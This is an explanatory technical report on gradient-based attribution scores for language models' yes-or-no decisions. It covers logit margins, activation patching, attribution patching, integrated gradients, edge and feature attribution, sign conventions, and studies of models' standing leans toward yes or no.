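# Gradient-based attribution scores for yes-or-no model decisions: sign, baseline, saturation and the search for the cause of errors

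## What happens inside a model when it answers yes or no?

Gradient-based attribution scores estimate how much each internal part of a neural network contributed to one of its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of such networks, often apply these scores to large language models answering questions with only two possible replies. Such questions are common in practice, since developers use language models to screen content, grade the output of other models and return pass-or-fail verdicts. They are also convenient to analyze because the decision comes down to a single number, and researchers can estimate how much each part of the network raised or lowered it.

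### From logits to a margin

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The logit is a score for how likely the token is to come next, and it can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one.

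Suppose the prompt ends by asking for a one-word answer. Only two of the many thousands of logits now matter, and their difference is the *margin*:

m = (yes logit) − (no logit)

The model answers yes when m is positive. Other tokens keep a little probability of their own, but once we compare only the two answers, they drop out of the softmax:

P(yes) = exp(yes logit) / [exp(yes logit) + exp(no logit)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−m)]

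The second step divides top and bottom by the exponential of the yes logit, which gives a function of m called the *sigmoid*. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, a margin of 3 gives 95% and a margin of −1 gives 27%. Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the probability. A vocabulary usually contains several versions of each answer. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) pools the probability of "Yes" with that of "Yes" preceded by a space before comparing them with "No".

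The probability is easier to understand than the margin, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that differences between logits are the more natural unit, because the parts of the network add to them directly. If a part always adds 2 to a margin that would otherwise be −1, it raises the probability of yes from 27% to 73%. If the margin would otherwise be 4, the same contribution raises the probability only from about 98% to just under 100%. The margin doesn't show whether the yes logit rose or the no logit fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits as well.

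### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks built from a stack of layers. For each token in the text, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and each layer adds to it.

*Attention heads* and *MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers* do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. MLP layers transform the information at a single position, and they consist of *neurons*, each of which produces one number. Researchers also work with units that aren't built into the model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network, trained afterwards, that re-expresses a vector inside the model as a combination of a few active *features* from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable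 concept. This report calls heads, MLP layers, neurons and features *components*, and calls the number or vector that a component produces on a given input its *activation*.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the additive structure out as an equation. In words:

final residual stream = starting vector + sum of everything the attention heads and MLP layers added

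At the last position in the text, the model multiplies the final residual stream by a fixed unembedding matrix to get the logits. The residual stream is a sum and this multiplication is linear, so the margin is approximately a sum in which each head and each MLP layer contributes a definite amount. This is only approximate because the model also rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Barez and colleagues treat that factor as constant for any one input.

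A model's components affect each other as well as the output, so a component's direct contribution can be zero while its total effect is large. For example, an early attention head may add nothing that favours either answer and still determine the answer, because a later MLP layer depends on the information the head moved. To find the total effect, one has to change the component and see how the output changes.

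### Gradient, ablation and activation patching

Imagine a neuron whose activation on some question is 2.0, in a model whose margin on that question is 1.2.

The *gradient* of the margin at this neuron is the rate at which the margin changes when the activation changes very slightly. If raising the activation from 2 to 2.01 raises the margin from 1.2 to 1.203, the gradient is 0.3. Software for training neural networks routinely computes gradients by working backwards from the output through the layers, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every component in the model.

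*Ablation* removes the component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, an average or some other uninformative value and letting the rest of the network recompute. If the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.4, the neuron contributed 0.8 toward yes on this question. Multiplying the gradient of 0.3 by the activation change of 2.0 would have given an estimate of 0.6, because the gradient describes only the first small step of that change.

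*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with its saved value, and measures how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. If they change substantially, the component has something to do with which landmark the prompt names. For a yes-or-no decision, the researcher would ask the model whether the Colosseum is in Rome, patch in activations from the same question about the Louvre, and record how far the margin drops.

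Patching is more selective than ablation because it uses a second input. Setting an activation to zero destroys all the information it carried, including that the text is in English, that it concerns a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. The Louvre prompt differs only in the landmark, so patching from it replaces only the information about the landmark. If the researcher had patched from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would have located components that track the language.

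Ablation and patching are experiments on the model itself, but they need a separate run for each component. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) notes that exact patching of N components takes N interventions per prompt, while gradients give an estimate for all N from one backward pass. The open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in all (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026). Bhatt and Ivanova's collection of yes-no questions holds about 6,600 items, so patching every head on every question would take some 6.8 million runs. Finer components are more numerous. Sparse autoencoders typically have 16 to 128 times as many features as the vector they decompose has entries, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and there may be one autoencoder for every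 layer. In the largest models the candidates can run to billions, according to *AtP* (2024). Scores that need only gradients are therefore appealing, at least as a way of deciding which components to test exactly.

### A model with two components

A toy model makes the bookkeeping easy to follow. It has two components, and its margin is their sum:

m = e + f

Component e's contribution varies from case to case with the evidence in the question. Component f adds 1 toward yes regardless of the question. The model runs on four cases.

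| Case | Correct answer | e | f | Margin m | P(yes) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 95% | yes, correct |
| B | yes | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | yes, correct |
| C | no | −2 | 1 | −1 | 27% | no, correct |
| D | no | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | yes, wrong |

Case D is the only error, a false positive. The model has the same activations in cases B and D, so it produces the same margin and the same answer. The two cases differ only in which answer is correct, a fact outside the model.

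### Standing leanings in real models

Component f resembles a bias found in real models, which lean toward one answer whatever the question. Bhatt and Ivanova measured this bias in 12 open-weight models from three families (Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1), using four sets of yes-no questions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, properties of objects and everyday situations. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, but all the models leaned moderately toward "No".

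The lean toward one answer can greatly reduce accuracy. On the reading-comprehension questions, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B split its answers about 91 to 9 between the two options and was right only 59% of the time. Bhatt and Ivanova then averaged the log-probability of each answer over a balanced sample of 100 questions and subtracted these averages from the log-probabilities on all the remaining questions. With two answers, this subtracts the same constant from every margin. Accuracy rose to about 88%, so the model had evidently already computed much of the relevant information about the text, but the lean was strong enough to hide it. The instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 87% and gained only two points. Larger models also tended to be less lopsided.

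Unlike the lean in the toy model, a real lean is constant only within narrow limits. Bhatt and Ivanova tried corrections computed in one setting on another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. Across yes-no and multiple-choice questions together, about 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, but only about 10% of those between models or between prompt formats did.

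The lean does not always favour "No", though the evidence for that direction is fairly broad. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts and found that rewording a neutral two-way choice as a yes-no question in English raised the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also moved toward "no" when asked whether they *disagreed*, where "no" means the opposite. But Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might" and found a nearly even split, with 15 models leaning toward yes and 14 toward no. The smallest Qwen3 model accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences when asked about them in the affirmative, but correctly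 rejected only 3% of the invalid ones. Models that take images as well as text can lean heavily toward yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports yes-rates above 90% for one such model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, on three benchmarks where yes was correct about half the time. The sign of f in the toy model is therefore a free choice, and a different model, or the same one under a different prompt, might require −1.

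A model that leans toward "no" might favour the word itself, whichever option the prompt prints second, or the act of rejecting a proposition. In an ordinary yes-no question these coincide. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them in 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, with ten models in 23 configurations. Each dilemma appeared both as "do you approve?" and as "do you oppose?", with "yes" printed first in half the prompts and "no" in the other half. A model with a settled stance should say yes to one question and no to the other. If it gives the same word to both, the word is influencing its answer; if its answers change with the printing order, position is also having an effect. Huang then replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label stood for the affirmative. Any preference for the affirmative that remains is a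 preference for the verdict itself. A separate set of numerical ratings was used to estimate the model's stance without a two-way choice.

The results differ sharply between models. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an overall lean of −0.91, toward "no", with −0.70 coming from the word and −0.21 from the printed position. Its pull toward either verdict was indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no overall lean (−0.08) and would have passed the usual test of asking the question both ways. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, the largest in the study. These estimates rest on at most 18 dilemmas each, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain, but the difference between the two models is too large for the small sample to explain.

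A model's yes or no can also conflict with the judgment its reply expresses. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models about short moral stories in six languages and had one of the eight, Claude Sonnet 5, judge what the full replies asserted. The opening yes or no conflicted with the sentence it introduced in 3.3% of replies to a plain question ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and 31.3% of replies to a negative one ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). The margin measures a preference between two words, so we can call it right or wrong only if the wording of the question fixes what each word would mean.

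Huang's dilemmas also show that a lean matters most near a tie. When a model's stance was firm, it answered consistently under both phrasings, but near a tie the answers split in a consistent direction. A fixed push added to variable evidence would produce this pattern, and cases B and D are also near a tie, with evidence of only −0.5. Most of these studies look only at the model's answers. Chan and colleagues intervened inside LLaVA-1.5 7B by moving the attention that its last eight layers gave to the tokens before the image onto the image and the question, and the yes-rate fell. But they changed all eight layers together. None of the studies shows that a real model keeps its lean in one component, as the toy model does, and the same behaviour could come from small pushes spread over hundreds of heads and neurons.

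## How are the three scores computed, and how are they related?

Gradient-times-activation, attribution patching and integrated gradients all estimate the result of the same experiment. We replace a component's activation a on some question with a *baseline* value a₀, let the rest of the model recompute, and record how much the *target* M changes. The target can be any single output number, such as the margin. The experiment is called ablation if the baseline is zero, and activation patching if the baseline is the component's activation on a second question.

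### Three estimates of one change

The neuron in the previous section had an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.3, and setting it to zero lowered the margin from 1.2 to 0.4. One curve that fits all these numbers is

M(a) = 0.4 + 0.5a − 0.05a²

Its gradient is 0.5 − 0.1a, so the curve is steeper near zero than it is at 2.

*Attribution patching* replaces the curve with the straight line that touches it at the actual activation. This is a first-order Taylor approximation:

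M(a₀) − M(a) ≈ (a₀ − a) × (gradient at a)

If the neuron's activation on a second question is 1.0, the estimate is (1 − 2) × 0.3 = −0.30. The margin on the curve falls from 1.2 to 0.85, a change of −0.35.

*Gradient-times-activation* needs no second question. It is simply

a × (gradient at a)

which for this neuron is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Putting a₀ = 0 into the attribution-patching formula gives −0.6, the same number with the opposite sign. The signs differ because attribution patching estimates the change that a replacement would cause, while gradient-times-activation estimates what the existing activation contributed. Papers also differ in the order in which they subtract the two activations. From here on, this section counts contributions, M(a) − M(a₀), so a positive score means that the component raised the target relative to its baseline.

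*Integrated gradients* uses the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the actual value:

(a − a₀) × (average gradient between a₀ and a)

With a zero baseline, the neuron's gradient falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.3. Its average is 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, exactly how much ablation lowered the margin. The score and the drop in margin always match when only one activation moves, because adding up a curve's slope over an interval gives its total rise. In a real model the formula for the curve is unknown, so researchers average the gradient over several evenly spaced points. A single point, at the actual activation, gives 0.6, the same as gradient-times-activation. Five points give 0.76 and twenty give 0.79.

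| | Formula | Baseline 0 | Baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | M(a) − M(a₀) | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Gradient-times-activation | a × gradient at a | 0.60 | – |
| Attribution patching, sign reversed | (a − a₀) × gradient at a | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | (a − a₀) × average gradient | 0.80 | 0.35 |

When a model's target is a plain sum, the gradient is the same everywhere and the three scores are equal. For example, in the toy model m = e + f with zero baselines, all three scores in case A are 2 for component e and 1 for component f.

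### Where the scores come from

Gradient-times-activation comes from a long-standing way of inspecting linear models, which is to multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. The gradient is a neural network's closest equivalent to a coefficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this product a reasonable starting point and propose integrated gradients as an improvement. They scored a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question, and not its internal parts. One of their test models predicted what kind of answer a question called for, and the scores showed that the name "charles" pushed it towards predicting a yes-or-no answer.

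Attribution patching applies a similar calculation inside the network. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a 2023 write-up of work begun at the AI company Anthropic, presented it as a fast way to find activations worth patching exactly. *AtP* traces the underlying approximation to papers from 2016 and 2017. Later in 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, extended the method from components to the connections between them.

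### When do the scores add up?

Suppose several activations a₁, a₂, … move together from their baselines to their actual values. A scoring method satisfies *completeness* if the scores add up to the total change in the target. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that this property gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. If the scores for a margin add up to the margin's total change, we can read a score of 0.8 as a contribution of 0.8 to that change.

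Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let t run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, with every activation moving in a straight line. Then

M(actual) − M(baseline) = ∫ (dM/dt) dt = Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ₀) ∫ (∂M/∂aᵢ) dt

The middle expression adds up the target's changes along the path. The chain rule splits each small change into one part per activation, and each term of the final sum is that activation's integrated-gradients score. A computer can only average over finitely many points, so the sum is slightly off. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, and they advise checking the sum and adding points if it is too far off. For a highly nonlinear translation model, they used 100 to 1,000 points.

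Gradient-times-activation satisfies completeness relative to a zero baseline when the target is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. It also does so for some nonlinear targets. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, if multiplying every activation by a positive number s multiplies the target by sᵏ, the scores add up to k times the target, so completeness holds when k is 1. This condition is met by a network that has no bias terms and whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

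In transformers, doubling everything in the final residual stream generally leaves the margin unchanged, because the stream is rescaled before the logits. This means k is 0 in Euler's theorem, so the gradient-times-activation scores of all the terms in the stream add up to almost exactly zero, however large the margin is. Barez and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the rescaling factor as a constant.

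Adding scores can also give the wrong total when one component feeds another. Suppose a component with activation a = 3 feeds a second component with activation c = 2a, and the target is c. Removing either one lowers the target by 6, and each gets a score of 6, so the scores sum to 12 although the target is only 6. Everything here is linear, so the error doesn't come from approximation. The sum counts the first component's contribution twice because the second component only passes it on. For this reason, Nanda warns that attribution-patching scores add up across heads in the same layer but not across a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8.

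### Two components that multiply

If the target is the product of two activations, M = ab, with a = 3, b = 2 and zero baselines, its value is 6.

The gradient with respect to a is b, so a's gradient-times-activation score is 3 × 2 = 6. The gradient with respect to b is a, so b's score is 2 × 3 = 6. The scores add up to 12, which is twice the target, by Euler's theorem for a product of two factors.

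For integrated gradients, a and b grow together from zero, a to 3 and b to 2. The gradient with respect to a therefore grows from 0 to 2 and averages 1, so the score for a is 3 × 1 = 3. The gradient with respect to b averages 1.5, so the score for b is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

| | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-activation | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, moving both together | 3 | 3 | 6 |
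| Fall in M when that component alone is zero | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Removing both components at once also lowers M by 6, not 12. Gradient-times-activation predicts each single ablation exactly, because M is linear in each activation when the other is fixed. Integrated gradients underestimates each single ablation by half but divides the total correctly. The score of 6 is therefore the right one for a researcher who wants to know the effect of removing one component, while the score of 3 is right for dividing the output among its causes. If integrated gradients moves only a and holds b at 2, it also gives 6, so a paper that reports the score should state which activations moved together.

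Unequal splits can also satisfy completeness. If a rises to 3 while b is still zero, M doesn't change and a gets nothing; when b then rises to 2, b gets all 6. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over every order in which the inputs could move one at a time also treats them alike. This rule gives 3 and 3 for the product too, but it can disagree with integrated gradients. When the target is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and zero baselines, integrated gradients gives all the credit, 1, to the smaller input, while the averaging rule gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

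Products like this are common in language models. An attention head multiplies information from other positions by weights that set how much of it to take, and both factors depend on the input. Most current models also use *gated* MLP layers, which multiply one number by another before adding the result to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that, once the other nonlinear operations are made linear, gradient-times-activation doubles each time its path passes through a gated MLP layer.

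### From two prompts to a list of scores

The following steps apply attribution patching to the question "Is the Colosseum in Rome?", using "Is the Louvre in Rome?" as the source of baselines.

1. Run the model on the Colosseum question and store every component's activation at every token position.
2. Run it on the Louvre question and store the same activations.
3. Compute the margin on the Colosseum run and make one backward pass from it, storing the gradient at every activation. Training a network requires gradients for its weights, but here the weights stay fixed.
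4. For each component, subtract one stored activation from the other, multiply by the stored gradient and add up the results.

The additions in step 4 are needed because most activations are vectors. Suppose a head's output at one position has two entries, which differ between the prompts by −1 and 0.5, and the gradients are 0.2 and 0.4. The products are −0.2 and 0.2, so the head scores zero at that position even though both entries changed. Adding the scores over positions gives one score for the whole head. Keeping them separate shows where in the text the head had its estimated effect and requires no further runs of the model.

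Gradient-times-activation skips step 2 and multiplies the gradient by the activation itself. Integrated gradients repeats steps 1 and 3 at several points between the baseline and the actual values, and averages the gradients before multiplying.

The gradient has to come from the run in which activations would be replaced. *AtP* and Syed and colleagues estimate the effect of inserting activations from the altered prompt into the original run, so they take gradients on the original run. Nanda estimates the effect of inserting original activations into the altered run, so he takes gradients on the altered run. In a nonlinear model the two gradients differ, so the scores can differ too, even for the same pair of prompts.

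Researchers usually average scores over many pairs of prompts. If a component raises the margin on half of them and lowers it equally on the other half, its average score is zero. *AtP* takes the absolute value of each pair's score before averaging, which prevents this cancellation but discards the direction of the component's effect.

### The cost of a score

Of the methods below, only exact patching needs more passes when the model has more components.

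| Method, for one pair of prompts | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of N components | N + 2 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-activation | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with n blended inputs | n + 1 | n |

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes roughly as much as four. On Bhatt and Ivanova's questions, patching every head in Llama-3.1-8B would take 6.8 million runs, while attribution patching would take the equivalent of about 26,000.

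Attribution patching saves more computation when the model is divided into finer components. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching each head separately at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions at once and then examine only the important heads position by position.

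*AtP* uses the scores as a filter. The researcher ranks the components by the size of their estimated effect, then patches them exactly, starting from the top, until enough have been tested. This exposes unimportant components with high scores but misses important ones with scores near zero, because they are too far down the list to be tested. Nanda therefore considers missed components the more serious failure for this use. A later section covers experiments on how often each failure occurs.

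### Scoring the connections between components

A head can affect the output through many later components, and its overall score doesn't show which ones. Since each component reads a sum of earlier outputs, we could replace one head's output in the input to a single later component and leave it unchanged everywhere else. Researchers call a connection from one component to a later one an *edge*. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers but 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

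*Edge attribution patching*, the method of Syed and colleagues, scores the edge from component u to component v as

(difference in u's output between the two prompts) × (gradient of the target at v's input)

Every number in this formula comes from the same three passes, so scoring edges instead of components requires many more multiplications but no extra runs of the model. The gradient at a component's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds, so a component's attribution-patching score equals the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges.

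A *circuit* is a subset of the model claimed to carry out the behaviour. Syed and colleagues build one by keeping the edges with the largest absolute scores, which can leave some edges leading nowhere. Hanna and colleagues instead work backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a part already chosen. Both methods use absolute scores because a component that works against the model's answer is still part of how the model reaches it.

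Edge attribution patching fails with one popular target, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. In the unpatched model, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and so is every score. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing other targets.

Hanna and colleagues avoid it by taking gradients at mixtures of the two prompts, a method they call *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG). The method mixes the vectors that represent the words at the bottom of the network, in proportions such as 20% original and 80% altered, or 40% original and 60% altered. The score of an edge is the difference in u's output between the two unmixed prompts, multiplied by the average gradient at v's input over the mixtures. Five mixtures were enough in their experiments, far fewer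 than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Hanna and colleagues suggest this is because choosing a good circuit may not require an accurate average, and because two similar prompts are probably closer together than an image is to a black screen. Averaging the gradients at only the two unmixed prompts worked about as well on five of their six tasks.

Integrated gradients lose the guarantee of completeness when applied this way to internal components, because an activation deep in the network may change unevenly even when the input moves evenly from one prompt to the other. For example, suppose the activation is t², where t is the fraction of the way travelled, and the target is the square of that activation. The gradient is then 2t², which averages 2/3, so the score is 2/3 although the target rises by 1. Arora and colleagues point out that an earlier method called *conductance*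 avoids this error by multiplying the gradient at each step by the activation's change over that step before summing. They consider it the most principled version, but recent benchmarks don't use it.

Another method blends the activations themselves. Hanna and colleagues credit it to Marks and colleagues, who developed it for sparse autoencoder features. Changing an early layer also changes every later one, so the method must handle one layer at a time and needs more computation for deeper models. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, it performed about as well as EAP-IG.

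### Scores for sparse autoencoder features

The same formulas apply to the features of a sparse autoencoder once the researcher inserts the autoencoder into the model, so that its reconstruction of a vector replaces the vector. A backward pass then gives a gradient for each feature, as it would for a neuron. Most features are inactive on any given token, so with a zero baseline their scores are exactly zero, however large their gradients, and the researcher has only a short list to examine.

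Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, derive gradient-times-activation as an approximation to the effect of setting a feature to zero. They average it over all the input tokens and keep only features with positive scores. To test whether the gradient adds anything to the activation, they used questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, had answered correctly. Removing the ten highest-scoring features from one layer left 51% of the answers correct, compared with 92% after removing the ten with the highest average activations. A strongly active feature can evidently have little effect on the answer, although the experiment doesn't show how close each score came to the feature's exact effect.

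An autoencoder never reproduces the original vector perfectly. Arora and colleagues treat the remainder as one more component with its own score. Without it, the features' scores would account only for the part of the vector that the autoencoder reproduces.

### Newer rules

*Relevance patching*, or RelP (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, *RelP*, 2025), keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, an older family of methods that pass an output's value backwards through a network by fixed rules. On the way back, RelP treats several quantities as constants: the factor that rescales the residual stream, the attention weights, and the fraction of its input that each neuron's activation function lets through. Where two numbers multiply, it halves the gradient. In the example M = ab this gives 3 and 3, the same as integrated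 gradients, but with one backward pass. On one language task in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching for MLP outputs rose from 0.006 to 0.956. However, because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends. Sundararajan and colleagues also objected in 2017 that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. RelP's scores also differ from those of EAP-IG. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the two methods across five models and six tasks and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same example.

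*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns its scores by training. Every component starts with a score of zero. Each training step draws a random number k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a weight of 0.7 then contributes 70% of its activation on the original prompt and 30% of its activation on the second prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the blended model still favours the original answer. After one step of basic gradient descent, the expected scores equal a form of integrated gradients with the average subtracted, and further training moves them away from it. The result is a ranking, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing and completeness doesn't apply. In September 2026 the method led a public benchmark for locating circuits, with 5.6 points against 1.95 for the runner-up.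 The benchmark measures how strongly the selected components favour the expected answer, and the whole model would score 1. The selected components can score higher than the whole model partly because the selection can leave out components that push against that answer.

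## What does a positive score mean, and toward which answer?

A score of +0.8 on a yes-or-no question can mean that the component raised the yes logit, pushed the margin toward yes, or pushed it toward the correct answer. Under another convention, it means that *removing* the component would have one of these effects. Papers use different conventions, often defined in a line of notation, so two papers can report opposite signs for a component while describing the same effect.

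### One logit or the margin

Suppose an attention head detects a yes-or-no question and raises both the yes and no logits by 3. If the target is the yes logit, the head scores 3 and may rank among the most important components in the model, but if the target is the margin, it scores 0 because it raises both logits equally.

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. With the same baseline, therefore, all three scoring methods obey

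score on the margin = (score on the yes logit) − (score on the no logit)

Components with very different effects on the two logits can get the same score on the margin:

| What the component does | Yes logit | No logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both equally | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Raises yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowers no | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Lowers both, but no by more | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The component in the last row has a negative score on the yes logit even though it moves the model toward yes.

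Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a model that should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A head that raises the logit of every name helps the model produce a name, but not choose Mary over John. Subtracting John's logit from Mary's removes this head from the results, while using Mary's logit alone may not. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a single logit has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the output unchanged. They suggest shifting the logits so that their average over the vocabulary is zero. This removes a change shared by all words, but a change shared only by "yes" and "no" would remain.

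The margin can mislead too. If a model strongly favours the wrong answer, an intervention that merely damages the model will bring the two logits closer together, which Heimersheim and Nanda warn looks like an improvement. For example, a margin that rises from −4 to 0 suggests a push of 4 toward yes, but the no logit may simply have collapsed. Detecting this requires inspecting the two logits separately. For a related reason, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, reports logits alongside probabilities. A component that demotes one option is visible in the logits, but after the softmax its effect can be indistinguishable from an average one.

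### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers who explain image classifiers had met the same problem. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) starts from a linear model with one logit per class. Adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class changes the feature's score for each class, but the model still makes the same predictions in the same way. Only the differences between the feature's scores for different classes stay the same. The paper shows that with two classes, the difference between the two weights is equivalent to the single weight in a model with one output and a sigmoid.

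Wang and Wang give the example of a photograph to which a classifier gave a 73% probability of being a northern fulmar and 22% of being a black-footed albatross. They scored regions of the image with GradCAM, which multiplies the activations in a late layer by averaged gradients, and then blurred the regions with negative scores for the albatross. This should have made the albatross more probable, but when the target was the albatross logit, the albatross's probability fell to 1%. Most of the bird raised both logits, but it raised the fulmar's more. When the target contrasted the albatross with the other classes, the same procedure raised the albatross's probability to 84%.

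The contrastive score is a region's score for one class minus a weighted average of its scores for all the others, with more weight on the more probable classes. For gradient methods, this is provably equivalent to explaining the class's softmax probability. If there are only two classes, the average is simply the region's score for the other class, so the contrastive score is the score on the margin.

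They repeated the test on photographs of 200 bird species, using images for which the model gave the second most probable species a probability above 10%. On average, this species had 29% of the top two species' combined probability. Keeping only the regions with negative scores for it should have lowered that share. The share fell to 14% with contrastive scores but rose to 42% with scores from the species' own logit.

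Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code and got 40% and 20% on the same test, again from a starting point of 29%. In another test they confirmed that nudging pixels along the gradient of a logit raises the logit without a matching rise in accuracy. They also found an error in a published equation, and found that the original experiments allowed nudges up to three times as large as the paper stated. Their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals.

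Eriksson and colleagues call Wang and Wang's main results "very expected", because the method explains the probability and Wang and Wang measured success by the change in probability. The objection is fair against the claim that contrastive explanations are better in general. It matters less for a yes-or-no decision, where we want to explain the relation between the two logits.

The reproduction also found that contrast adds little when one class dominates. On images where the runner-up had a probability below 10%, keeping the positive regions left the top class at about 98% with either target. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many improbable classes cancel one another in the weighted average. This can't happen with the margin, which has only one alternative to subtract. They also think that comparing the correct class directly with the wrongly chosen one could help with misclassified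 images. The margin already makes that comparison when a yes-or-no answer is wrong.

### Presence or removal

The scores so far measure what a component's presence contributes. *AtP* instead subtracts the target's value before the replacement from its value after, so a helpful component gets a negative score. Zhang and colleagues, who correct attribution patching with exact measurements, also define the change as the altered prompt's activation minus the original's. Multiplying by −1 converts one convention into the other. If the target is a loss, which falls as the model improves, the sign flips again.

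The sign of a score also depends on the direction of patching. The *clean* prompt shows the behaviour, and the *corrupted* prompt is an altered version of it. *AtP* inserts corrupted activations into the clean run, which is called *noising*. Zhang and Nanda do the reverse, *denoising*, and measure how much of the clean behaviour returns. A helpful component therefore scores positive in their paper and negative in *AtP*, although both subtract the unpatched result from the patched one.

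Say the margin is 2 on the Colosseum question and −2 on the Louvre question, and one head accounts for half of the difference. If the components' contributions add, noising this head lowers the margin from 2 to 0, an effect of −2, and denoising it raises the margin from −2 to 0, an effect of +2.

When components don't simply add, the two directions can differ in more than sign. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. Let two components A and B both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and patch only A:

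| How the target depends on A and B | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed: M = AB | 1 → 0, effect −1 | 0 → 0, effect 0 |
| Either is enough: M = A + B − AB | 1 → 1, effect 0 | 0 → 1, effect +1 |

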